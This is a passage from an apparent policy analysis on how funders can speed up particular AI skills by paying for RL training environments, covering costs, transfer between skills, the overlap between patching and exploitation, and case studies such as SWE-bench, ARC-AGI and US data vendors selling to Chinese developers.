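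Professional judgement also still comes from people. The Tencent project began with experts describing how they work. A teacher, for instance, might explain how to compare students' answers with a model answer, group the mistakes and choose material to address them. AI could then use that description to create many tasks from different tests and textbooks. Similarly, in *Micius-Flash* (2026), experts review realistic work scenarios in semiconductor engineering, and a pipeline then turns these into environments and tasks. An expert's time can therefore produce many more tasks than before, but a field without a willing expert doesn't benefit.

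Grading open-ended work remains difficult even with expert descriptions. The Tencent researchers compared ways of choosing which 1,000 attempts to use for fine-tuning. The resulting model scored 10.9 on APEX-Agents when a program that checked exact facts graded the attempts, 11.2 when a language model judged their quality, and 15.4 when the two grades were averaged. Policy analysis would probably need a similar combination, because a memo can have every figure right and still give poor advice. A language model that judges the advice may reward writing that only sounds like good analysis unless experts check its grades.

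Reusing a trusted grader can avoid some of these problems. Huang and colleagues use an AI system to change an existing environment while keeping its original grader. In a household game where the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the system might hide the mug in a drawer, limit what the player can see, or add another task afterwards. Agents that learned from the altered environments scored up to 9 points higher on unseen tasks than agents that learned from the originals. Most of these agents learned by collecting written advice from experience, but the altered environments also raised scores in RL by up to 6.5 points.

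### How generation changes the replacement delay

Faster construction helps both the funder and the developer. The earlier timeline gave the developer three months to build and the funder four, plus two for checks. If generation cuts building to one month for both and checks still take two, the funder's set would be ready in month 3 instead of month 6. If the developer still started work on the skill as originally planned, the replacement delay would be about a month longer.

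The delay shrinks if developers start sooner because tasks are cheap. A company that couldn't justify assigning five engineers to forecasting might run an existing pipeline on the subject over a few weeks. The table shows what happens if developers start twice as early on skills that are easy to grade, with no change for the two skills that depend heavily on expert judgement. These are illustrations, and no developer has published the dates needed to test them.

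| Skill | Earlier estimate | Faster building only | Faster building and earlier start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching common software | 0 to 6 months | 0 to 7 months | 0 to 2.5 months |
| Running alignment experiments | 0 to 3 months | 0 to 4 months | 0 to 1 month |
| Forecasting | 3 to 15 months | 4 to 16 months | 1 to 7 months |
| Judgement specific to alignment research | 6 to 15 months | 6 to 15 months | 6 to 15 months |
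| Policy analysis | 9 to 33 months | 9 to 33 months | 9 to 33 months |

The figures for policy analysis may be too high. The Tencent project covered 40 professional fields at once, and a developer doing the same could include something close to policy work without making it a priority. The developer would still need suitable experts and a working grader. The figures for common software could be too low if the available programs and attacks turned out to be poor training material.

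### What a funder should pay for

Outsiders can use the same tools. *ProgAgent* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to suggest tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to help build them. After filtering, 215 tasks remained, each in four sizes, and the paper used them to train small open-weight models. A foundation could hire a similar team without first building its own AI system.

A funder could buy almost 1.6 million environments like the AutoEnv games for $10 million, at $6.34 each. Training on them all would cost about $16 million even if each needed only $10 of compute, and nobody has shown that so many small games would be worth training on. When tasks are this cheap, the developer's willingness to train on them matters more than how many the funder can afford.

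At $2,000 each, 5,000 realistic tasks would cost $10 million. If generation and automated testing cost $100 per task, and an expert spends an hour on each at $100 an hour, the total falls to $1 million. If each task needs ten hours of expert work, the total is $5.5 million. A funder therefore saves least in fields where expert judgement is scarce, which is also where its head start is likely to last longest.

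The money saved could go to things a developer can't easily generate, such as access to old industrial software, former officials' assessments of policy memos, or alignment experiments with known faults. A funder should also let developers modify its environments. If the grader is sound, a developer can use AI to make harder versions as its models improve, which could keep the environments useful for longer.

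Cheap generation may also make it harder to get a developer to take donated tasks, because the developer will have more acceptable tasks of its own waiting to be used. A funder might do better to offer a small set of tasks with reliable graders and evidence that current models fail them for reasons that matter. Where a developer collects failures from partners, as DeepSeek does, a foundation could instead pay security engineers or policy analysts to use the model in their work and report its mistakes. The developer might then use its pipeline to turn those reports into training tasks at its own expense.

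## How far targeted training changes one skill and not others

When developers train a model on one skill, it usually gets much better at that skill. This changes the order in which it learns skills only if other training wouldn't have taught it the same thing and competing skills don't improve just as quickly. Researchers have trained models, mostly small open ones, on one subject and tested them on several, and how far the gains carry over depends heavily on the skill. One small model gained almost as much in mathematics from chat training as from mathematics training, but it needed chat training to become really good at conversation.

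### Four hundred new environments

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested whether new environments can improve a model that has stopped learning from its old tasks. They built 400 environments by hand, each with one program that generates problems and another that checks the answers. The problems include sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals, and the model must solve them without running code. Once the model gets 90% of an environment's hardest current problems right, the environment starts generating harder ones, so the model doesn't run out of difficult problems as it does with a fixed set of tasks.

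Zeng and colleagues started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). Its developers had already trained it on about 136,000 problems for more than 20,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), until its scores levelled off. Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of continuing its training and tested the results on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logical reasoning.

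| Further training on | GPU-hours | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 400 new environments | About 1,100 | 3.37 points |
| The original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |

The new environments produced about 22 times as much improvement per GPU-hour. That ratio would be much lower for a model that was still learning from its old problems. In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained with RL for reasoning. They trained two copies for the same number of steps, one on the 400 environments and the other on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. The copy trained on the environments scored about 2 points higher on average. It did better at coding and logic and about equally well on AIME, a mathematics competition.

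The team also trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Training on more environments raised scores on the unseen ones for all four models, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from variety, not the amount of data. A funder who wants a skill to carry over to new situations should therefore pay for varied environments. But developers that train on a wide range of environments will also improve skills that none of those environments targets, which leaves less for a funder to add.

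*RLVE* is good evidence that outsiders can improve a model its developers had already trained extensively. Because its environments target reasoning in general, the paper doesn't show how well a funder could improve one skill ahead of others.

### A simulated computer shop

CoreCraft, an environment made by the vendor Surge AI, is closer to what a funder would buy. It simulates an online PC parts shop's customer support department, with more than 2,500 records and 23 software tools. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, used it to train GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. Experts listed the requirements for each task. A second model judged each answer against those requirements, and the reward was the share it met.

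The model made one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. Surge gives no compute figure, but the 16,000 rollouts would have cost $1,600 to $16,000 at the earlier estimate of $0.10 to $1 per rollout, or $120,000 at the $7.50 per rollout implied by Mechanize's assumptions. Buying 1,000 tasks at the usual market price would cost $200,000 to $2 million, so the tasks are probably the main expense in a run this short.

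| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 150 CoreCraft tasks kept out of training | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel (several software requests at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple (single software requests) | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The trained model passed more CoreCraft tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 (33.5%) and almost as many as GPT-5.1 (36.9%), both leading commercial models in late 2025. This suggests that training on a thousand good tasks can make an open model about as good as stronger general models at one kind of work.

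Toolathlon is the most informative of the outside tests because its tasks, such as managing servers and grading coursework, have little to do with selling computer parts. The number of its 108 tasks that the model solved in all three attempts rose from 10 to 19. The model also took about 33 steps per task instead of 28, so some of the gain may come from checking its work more persistently.

Mehta and colleagues attribute the gain to the environment's quality, diversity and realism, but they didn't train the model on a simpler environment for comparison. Any reasonable practice with software tools might have produced much of the same gain. All the outside tests involve using tools, so they wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at mathematics or writing. Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that its environments work.

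### A separate model for each task

Training on a single task can make a small model better at that task than a much larger one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on each of 12 machine-learning tasks, such as identifying plants from their leaves. They compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from 2024, which worked on each task for 24 hours without further training. They report that the small model did better on 8 of the 12 tasks and that its results were 22% better on average. Training took one to three days on eight GPUs for each task, or roughly 200 to 600 GPU-hours.

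This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old. It is also weak evidence about machine-learning skill in general. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the small model for each task, tested it on that same task and used the best of 128 attempts. They also chose tasks for which the small model could already submit a valid entry. An AI developer wants one model that can handle new tasks, and the experiment didn't test whether practising on one task helped with another.

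### When other training would have taught the skill

A funder can take credit only for the part of a gain that the developer's other training wouldn't have produced. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide figures for estimating this in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been through post-training, on 5,000 prompts each, using 21 to 27 GPU-hours per run. They trained one copy on competition mathematics and used a program to check its final answers. They trained another on ordinary chat requests and scored its replies with a reward model, which predicts what answers people will prefer.

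| Test | Before training | After mathematics training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

On MATH500, mathematics training added 8.2 points and chat training added 7.6. A developer already planning the chat training would therefore gain only 0.6 points by replacing it with donated mathematics problems. Coding improved by about 24 points with either kind of training, even though the mathematics problems involved almost no programming.

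Chat training, by contrast, improved conversation by 56.9 points, of which mathematics training could have supplied 25.6. The other 31.3 points, more than half of the gain, depended on practising conversation. Yin and colleagues also found that most of the improvement in mathematics and coding appeared with 1,000 prompts, while conversation kept improving as they added more chat prompts. A large donated set of prompts is therefore most useful for a skill that the model doesn't learn from other training.

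Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, suggest a way to predict which skills those are. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 tasks from one of six subjects. Both models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when they trained on something else. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, reading tables or predicting a program's output only when they trained on tasks of that kind.

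Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from the text that models learn from before RL. Mathematics, coding and science are common in that text, so almost any RL can bring out abilities the models already have. Models have seen much less of the other three subjects, so they probably have to learn something new.

If this is right, models will learn a good deal about patching common software from ordinary coding tasks, because the web is full of code and discussions of bugs. Control software for water pumps is much rarer, so a funder's tasks could make more difference there. The effect on policy analysis is harder to predict, because models have read many policy papers but few records of whether the advice turned out to be good.

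Frontier models have had extensive training in mathematics, coding and conversation, so they have probably already made many of the easy gains that Yin and colleagues measured. The raw gain on a funded skill will nearly always look larger than the gain relative to the developer's next-best use of the same compute.

### When other skills get worse

Spillover can also be negative. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four simulated environments and tested it in all four. They ran each experiment three times, for 150 training steps. The table shows percentage-point changes in success rate for a model first fine-tuned on examples from three of the environments.

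| Environment used for training | Change in that environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | +60.6 | −6.7 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| SciWorld (laboratory work) | +20.2 | −2.2 |

All twelve results outside the training environment were losses. They were much smaller than the gains, but some were large relative to the starting point. Training on household chores cut success at laboratory work from 18% to 10%.

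Liu and colleagues found that training environments did less harm to other skills if they gave the model more to read and required longer plans. Realism didn't explain which environments did the least harm. The abstract Sokoban puzzle preserved more laboratory skill than the household simulation, although the household tasks look far more like laboratory work. Four environments are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a reason to doubt Surge's view that realism is a key factor.

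To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to what the model saw during training. The model trained on online shopping with these details completed 25.8% of household tasks, up from 21.9% before training. When trained without them, it completed 17.0%. A funder could ask its environment builders to add such details at little cost.

Some apparent losses of skill come more from the test than from the model. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, coding or puzzles. Training the base version on about 10,000 problems from Countdown, a number game, raised its score on the game from 1% to 77% but lowered its average coding score from 67% to 30%. The same training lowered the coding score by only about 2 points in a version already fine-tuned to follow instructions. When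 the base version was trained on code instead, its mathematics scores fell, partly because it had picked up rigid answer formats that the tests couldn't parse.

A single test can also give the wrong idea of how training affects coding. After the first version trained on ordinary mathematics problems, its scores on two coding tests moved in opposite directions, rising from 70% to 82% on HumanEval and falling from 65% to 39% on MBPP. Yin and colleagues, who started from a newer model, found that mathematics training raised both scores.

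Frontier developers can limit such losses because they start with heavily trained models and mix many kinds of tasks. In one of Yin and colleagues' comparisons, replacing half the mathematics prompts with chat prompts lowered the MATH500 score only from 78.8 to 78.6 and raised the conversation score from 34.3 to 54.0. Adding a donated set to a broad mix may therefore do very little harm to the model's other skills.

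### Defensive and offensive security

Training a model on patching tasks could also help attackers, because patching and attacking a program both require understanding it and finding its flaws. The model then writes a repair if it is patching, or an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) if it is attacking.

None of the experiments above measured security skills, but their methods would work for this question. A developer could train one copy of a model on patching tasks and another on ordinary coding tasks, using the same amount of compute for each, then test both on patching and exploitation. Suppose the results were as follows.

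| Skill | Before training | After ordinary coding tasks | After patching tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 30% | 38% | 50% |
| Exploitation | 20% | 25% | 33% |

Patching improved by 20 points, but 8 of those would have come from ordinary coding tasks. The funded tasks added the other 12 points, and also added 8 points to exploitation.

These gains are easier to compare when converted into time. Suppose models would otherwise improve by 2 points a month at patching and 1.6 points a month at exploitation. The funded tasks then bring patching forward by six months and exploitation by five, so the defenders' head start grows by only one month. It would have grown by five months if the tasks had added just 1.6 points to exploitation. All these numbers are invented, but they show why a large gain in patching could have little effect on the order in which the two skills arrive.

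The experiments give conflicting hints about how much patching practice would help attackers. The gains Liu and colleagues measured stayed within the training environment, but in Yin and colleagues' experiments, coding improved with every kind of training tested. Security is probably closer to the second case, because defenders and attackers work with the same code and need much of the same knowledge.

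Task design may reduce the overlap. A task could give the model the flaw's location and a working attack, so that the reward depends only on the repair. The model would then get less practice at finding flaws, which is probably the most useful skill for an attacker. But defenders also need to find flaws, so the funder would have to decide whether the smaller spillover was worth a less capable defensive model. Seeing thousands of working attacks could also teach the model something about writing them, so the funder would still need to test its ability to exploit flaws.

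### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues found very similar patterns at 7 billion and 32 billion, which is some evidence that the results don't depend on one particular size. Only CoreCraft used a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and it didn't test an alternative environment or any skill unrelated to tools.

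Results from small models with little post-training, as in the Tencent project on office work, can easily overstate the benefits of a new set of tasks. Larger models might also transfer what they learn more readily. That would help a funded skill carry over to real work, but it could also increase spillover into other skills.

The runs were also short. Reflection AI used more than 100 million rollouts to train its model, over 6,000 times as many as Surge used for CoreCraft. A developer training for that long might get much more out of the same environments, or might find that they stop helping after the first few days. *RLVE* suggests that environments with adjustable difficulty would keep helping for longer, but its main run used only about a twentieth as much compute as the model's earlier training.

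Many of the tests resemble the training. CoreCraft's held-out tasks are set in the same fictional company as its training tasks, and τ²-Bench Retail also covers retail customer service. Even Toolathlon measures success in prepared software with known answers. A higher score on these tests doesn't show that a model would be more useful to a real support department.

Researchers usually train on one set of tasks at a time to isolate its effect, but a developer would combine a funded set with thousands of others. Measuring what the set adds to that mix would require comparing training runs with and without it, as developers already do for purchased data.

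### How much a model learns from each attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord questions how far gains from RL can scale, based on how much information a model receives for each token it generates. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

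When a model learns to predict text, it can learn from every token. Ord puts the information available at up to 16 bits per token early in training and about 3 bits once the model predicts well. In RL with pass-or-fail grading, the model gets at most one bit for a whole rollout. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens and 0.000001 for a rollout of a million. Ord estimates that, since the move to RL, an hour of training has given a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information to learn from as before.

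Difficulty affects the amount as well. For a task with pass rate *p*, the average information from one attempt is at most:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This gives 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.14 at 2%.

A $10 million budget could buy 5,000 patching tasks. With 320 rollouts per task and 100,000 tokens per rollout, the model would generate 160 billion tokens and receive at most 1.6 million bits of feedback. Predicting the same number of tokens of ordinary text would provide about 480 billion bits, 300,000 times as much.

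Ord warns against reading too much into such ratios. They compare upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Graders can also award partial credit, which gives the model more than one bit per rollout. Finally, some information is far more valuable than the rest. Knowing whether a patch worked is more useful for learning to patch than knowing the exact wording of a hasty website comment.

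In CoreCraft, the model's pass rate rose by 11 points after very little feedback. If each task had seven requirements, the share met could take eight values, so each grade would carry at most three bits. The 16,000 rollouts would have supplied at most 48,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. The model probably mostly learned to make better use of abilities it already had, such as taking steps in the right order and applying every condition in a request. Learning a large body of new facts from pass-or-fail grades would be much slower. To teach a model about obscure industrial software, a funder might do better to supply manuals and worked examples before any RL.

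Ord attributes the success of RL to the great depth it produces in a narrow area. He points out that when DeepMind trained a system on one Atari game, the system usually found it harder to learn another. He expects RL to give language models fewer unplanned abilities than training on text did, and he expects the gap to widen as developers rely more on RL.

This would help a funder in two ways. Training on office work would teach less about alignment research, so the funded environments would add more, and training on patching would improve other skills less. Liu and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Yin and colleagues' results count against it, at least for small models and short problems, and *RLVE* suggests that developers can broaden the gains somewhat by using many different environments. The prediction is mainly about very long tasks, which these experiments barely cover.

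For long tasks, Ord's argument about compute is more certain than his prediction about breadth, because a longer attempt uses more compute but still ends in a single pass or fail. A funder who wants models to run alignment experiments lasting several days should therefore expect developers to need far more compute per task than for fixing a bug.

Partial credit can help a model learn. Yang and colleagues gave their small model extra marks for steps such as loading the data and training a model, and report that its best solutions were 22% better than without them. A patching task could similarly award separate marks for finding the flaw, blocking the attack and keeping the program working. The model would learn faster, but the marks for finding flaws would reward a skill that attackers also use.

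## Cases in which outsiders supplied the tasks and a skill followed

Frontier models have several times improved at a kind of work after outsiders built tasks for it. Academics built SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs; a non-profit runs the ARC-AGI puzzles; and American vendors sell environments to Chinese developers. The record is longest for software, but developers wanted coding ability so much that they would probably have trained for it anyway. ARC-AGI is better evidence of outside influence, because hardly anyone would pay for a model that solves its puzzles.

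### SWE-bench

A group led from Princeton University released SWE-bench, a set of problems from 12 Python projects, in 2023. The best model in the group's first paper solved about 2% of them. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o model could solve about a third of these at the time. The record rose to 74.9% a year later and 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). That month the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

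Engineers examined 138 benchmark problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that weren't in the bug report. For example, one problem's tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for fixes to additional bugs that the report didn't include. The 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that, and their slow progress in the last six months may have been due more to bad tests than to limits on their ability.

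The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning drew on the release notes of Django, a web framework, which named a setting that the tests required but the bug report didn't mention. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID.

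Thirty-one problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the record had risen in six months, so nobody can read the last few points as a gain in skill. This doesn't prove that memorization explains the rise, since earlier models presumably memorized some answers too.

Scores also depend on the software through which a model works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that the institute made a major upgrade to this software and to the token limits in February 2026. The main models did significantly better when the institute retested them, although nobody had trained them further.

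A funder wants models to practise on many similar bugs and get better at new ones, so it gains nothing if a model just remembers a Django fix. There is some evidence that developers trained models this way. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments used to follow the SWE-bench Verified format. Newer ones imitate an engineer's whole workplace, including GitHub, a project tracker and a code editor. Smaller developers list SWE-bench-style collections in their training data, and DeepSeek extracted tens of thousands of tasks of this kind from GitHub. The format academics designed for SWE-bench therefore seems to have shaped what vendors built and what at least some developers trained on.

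SWE-bench probably didn't determine whether models learned to code. OpenAI was already training o1 on programming problems in 2024, and customers were willing to pay for coding tools. The raw material for SWE-bench, bug reports linked to fixes and their tests, was available in public repositories. OpenAI paid for three expert reviews of each of 1,699 problems when it made the Verified set, and a company willing to do that could have built its own benchmark from the start. SWE-bench may have brought this style of training forward by some months, and it gave developers a common score to compete on. A larger claim would need evidence that developers were neglecting software repair before 2023 and would have continued to neglect it.

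### ARC-AGI

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the puzzles in 2019 as a test of how well a system learns something new. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the test and keeps some puzzles private for scoring.

For five years language models did very badly on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computation. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained this version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. A leading developer had therefore trained on tasks an outsider designed, for a skill with no obvious customers.

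The o3 that OpenAI released to the public the following April allows a rough comparison. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained this version on ARC-AGI puzzles, and it scored 53% at its medium setting, at least 23 points below the early version. Practice on the puzzles may account for only part of that gap, because the released model was also smaller and had been tuned for chat and other products. Even without training on the puzzles, the released model was 48 points ahead of GPT-4o, about two-thirds of the early version's lead at its lower setting. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than practice, probably the general move to training models to reason. The early o3 had also made a large jump on FrontierMath, a test from a different outsider on a different subject.

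ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The public version of o3 scored about 3% on it, and by December 2025 a version of GPT-5.2 had passed 50%. Developers have disclosed much less about how they trained for ARC-AGI-2. In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize noted that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour scheme in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers. The model had evidently been trained on ARC-AGI material. Google could have done this deliberately, or the material could have been in ordinary web text.

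Without ARC Prize, developers would have had little reason to train models on coloured-grid puzzles, so the replacement delay for that narrow skill might have been very long. The effect on anything useful is harder to see, because the puzzles are meant to test general reasoning, which developers were already pursuing, and a model that practised on them may mainly have learned their conventions. The case is somewhat encouraging for a foundation interested in patching or forecasting, since a well-known test got a developer's attention without a market behind it, although ARC-AGI was five years old by then.

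### American environments in Chinese models

Chinese developers buy a good deal of training material from American vendors, though the total is uncertain. In November 2026, ChinaTalk put it at roughly half a billion dollars for data of all kinds. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, which summarises a Forbes investigation, gives the same figure as the yearly spending of the six largest Chinese developers. The figure is weakly sourced, since two entrepreneurs told Forbes that they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

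The known figures for individual vendors account for only a small part of the estimated half billion dollars. Mercor reportedly got 2% of its revenue from China in the second quarter of 2026. If that quarter brought in half of the company's revenue for the first six months, the Chinese share was about $6 million, or $25 million a year. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from Chinese customers. Together that makes $75 million, or 15% of the total. Surge, Turing and others would have to supply the rest, unless the estimate is too high. Mercor's own account suggests that the trade is small. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that its chief executive confirmed in December that the company has Chinese customers but put them at less than 1% of revenue.

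The most specific claim about a purchase is that Mercor sold Alibaba environments for software engineering. ChinaTalk saw data showing the sale, and an anonymous source at a Chinese developer said that their company buys from Mercor too. Forbes had earlier described messages between Mercor and an Alibaba employee that suggested a purchase, but it didn't identify the product.

The claims about Surge are less direct. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and to Z.ai, which makes GLM. ChinaTalk also found what it calls possible evidence of sales to Tencent. The reports establish less about most of the other vendors. EconoTimes points out that the nine companies on ChinaTalk's list do different kinds of work, and that some of the companies may never have sold an environment to a Chinese developer.

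Vendors often sell the same product to several buyers. Reselling a finished dataset costs almost nothing extra, and the American vendor Micro1 earns a gross margin of 80 to 90% on the data it resells, according to Inc. Russia, which relays a TechCrunch report. Surge advertises its experience with American developers, offering environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". If a foundation lets a vendor keep the resale rights to its patching tasks, some of the buyers may therefore be in China. Such sales would spread both the defensive skill and any offensive spillover widely.

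### Whether the buyers improved at what they bought

SemiAnalysis believes that access to Surge's environments played a major part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. This is the strongest public claim that purchased environments changed a finished frontier-class model, but it is unverified. Testing it would require a list of the subjects bought, the delivery dates, and scores in those subjects and others before and after delivery, none of which are public.

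Vendors' experiments show that such an effect is possible. In a guide published in September 2026, Mercor describes training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. The share of 480 separate test tasks that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.1% to 27.3%, EconoTimes reports. At $200 to $2,000 a task, a training set of that size would cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million. Surge got a similar gain, 11 points, when it trained GLM-4.6 on its simulated computer shop. If Z.ai had indeed bought Surge's environments before it released that model, the model still had plenty of room to improve on Surge's later ones. But Mercor chose both the training tasks and the test, and it doesn't say in the guide that Alibaba bought anything.

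The main rival explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into industry. Its findings, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, include companies and universities using OpenAI's models to make training data for Qwen. Distillation is cheaper than buying a replica of an office program and training a model in it. ChinaTalk notes that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from fine-tuning on examples than from RL, and suggests that heavy use of distillation in China could be the reason.

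Distillation is hard to rule out as an alternative explanation because it should produce gains in the same subjects as buying environments. Suppose an American developer trains its model on slide-making environments, a Chinese developer buys the same environments, and the Chinese model gets better at making slides. It might have improved without the purchase, because its developer could have collected thousands of good slide decks from the American model. Even a perfect match between the subjects a company bought environments for and the subjects in which its model improved wouldn't show which explanation was right.

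Ali Ansari, the founder of Micro1, says his company doesn't sell to Chinese developers, and he cites Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a result of other companies selling to them. He competes with those companies for customers and investors, and his remark gives no way to separate the effect of purchased data from that of everything else that went into the model.

If American vendors had refused to sell, Chinese developers would have had other sources, since DeepSeek has automated much of its own production and China has data vendors too. The American vendors would then mostly be saving them time. Forbes' reporting suggests that ready-made data spares Chinese developers months of development and testing, because an American customer has already found the faults. Those months matter in a fast-moving field, but the buyers themselves chose which skills to get sooner. The trade is good evidence that an environment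 made for one developer can be useful to another. We can learn little from it about whether an outsider with its own priorities could change what either developer trains.

### Are developers' models growing apart?

If the choice of training tasks matters, developers that choose different tasks should end up with models that are good at different things. Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz in February 2026 that some developers were concentrating on coding and others on businesses or consumers. This may be an early sign of such a split. Rane also said that RL carries over to new situations only to some extent and has "fundamental limitations". If he is right, developers can't count on coding practice to teach accounting, and the tasks they choose will affect what their models are good at.

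Rane described what developers are aiming for and gave no test results. He may also see only part of the market, because the customers Kantrowitz names are Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, not OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that sells specialised environments benefits if customers believe that models now differ according to their training environments.

Other forces make the models more alike. Vendors sell the same environments to competitors, developers train on one another's outputs through distillation, and all of them try to score well on the same well-known benchmarks. To check whether models are diverging, someone could test each developer's best model once a year on a fixed set of skills and subtract the model's average score from its score on each skill. If the remaining differences between developers grew from year to year, and each developer's strengths matched the tasks it was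 ordering, Rane's account would have real support. For now, his statement is weak evidence that choices of training tasks show up in finished models, though it fits the laboratory results in which conversation and logic improved properly only with direct practice.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

The SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and Chinese sales cases don't show what would have happened without the outsider. Comparing scores before and after doesn't isolate the outsider's effect, because models were improving at nearly everything. The usual remedy is to measure progress on a similar skill that got no outside help and subtract it from progress on the skill that did. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

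Suppose a foundation wants models to repair the control software of water pumps. It looks for a second skill that is similar in everything that affects progress, such as repairing the control software of lifts. Models should be about equally good at both skills and have been improving at about the same speed, customers should want both about equally, and both should be equally easy to grade. The foundation builds training tasks and a private test for each skill, then tosses a coin to decide which one's training tasks to release. It runs both tests on the leading models before the release and again a year later.

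effect = (change in the skill with released tasks) − (change in the matched skill)

The scores below are invented.

| Skill | Before release | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump software (tasks released) | 20% | 48% | +28 points |
| Lift software (tasks held back) | 22% | 38% | +16 points |

Judging by the comparison with lift software, the tasks account for 12 of the 28 points that models gained in pump scores. Models improved at lift software by about 1.3 points a month without such help, so 12 points equals roughly nine months of ordinary progress.

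The coin toss matters because foundations tend to pick subjects that experts are starting to worry about, and developers are often about to work on the same subjects. Without the toss, the comparison could overstate the foundation's effect by including progress that developers would have made anyway. The foundation can still release the tasks it held back once the year is over.

SWE-bench's history suggests some precautions. The tests have to stay private, or memorized answers will inflate the later scores. Engineers should check for faulty graders before the first measurement, because these can cap scores and hide late progress. Both measurements also have to use the same software and token limits, given how much Epoch AI's upgrade changed its results. It would help to compare models that share the same initial training. ChinaTalk says releases within one generation do, such as Claude Opus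 5 and Opus 5.5, so any difference between them comes from post-training.

Practice on pump software probably also helps with lift software, which makes the measured effect too small. If 4 of the 16 points for lifts came from pump practice, the tasks added 16 points to pump repair, not 12, though 12 points is still the right figure for how much more pump repair improved than lift repair. A less similar comparison skill would reduce this overlap, but its progress would be a poorer guide to how much pump repair would have improved without the tasks.

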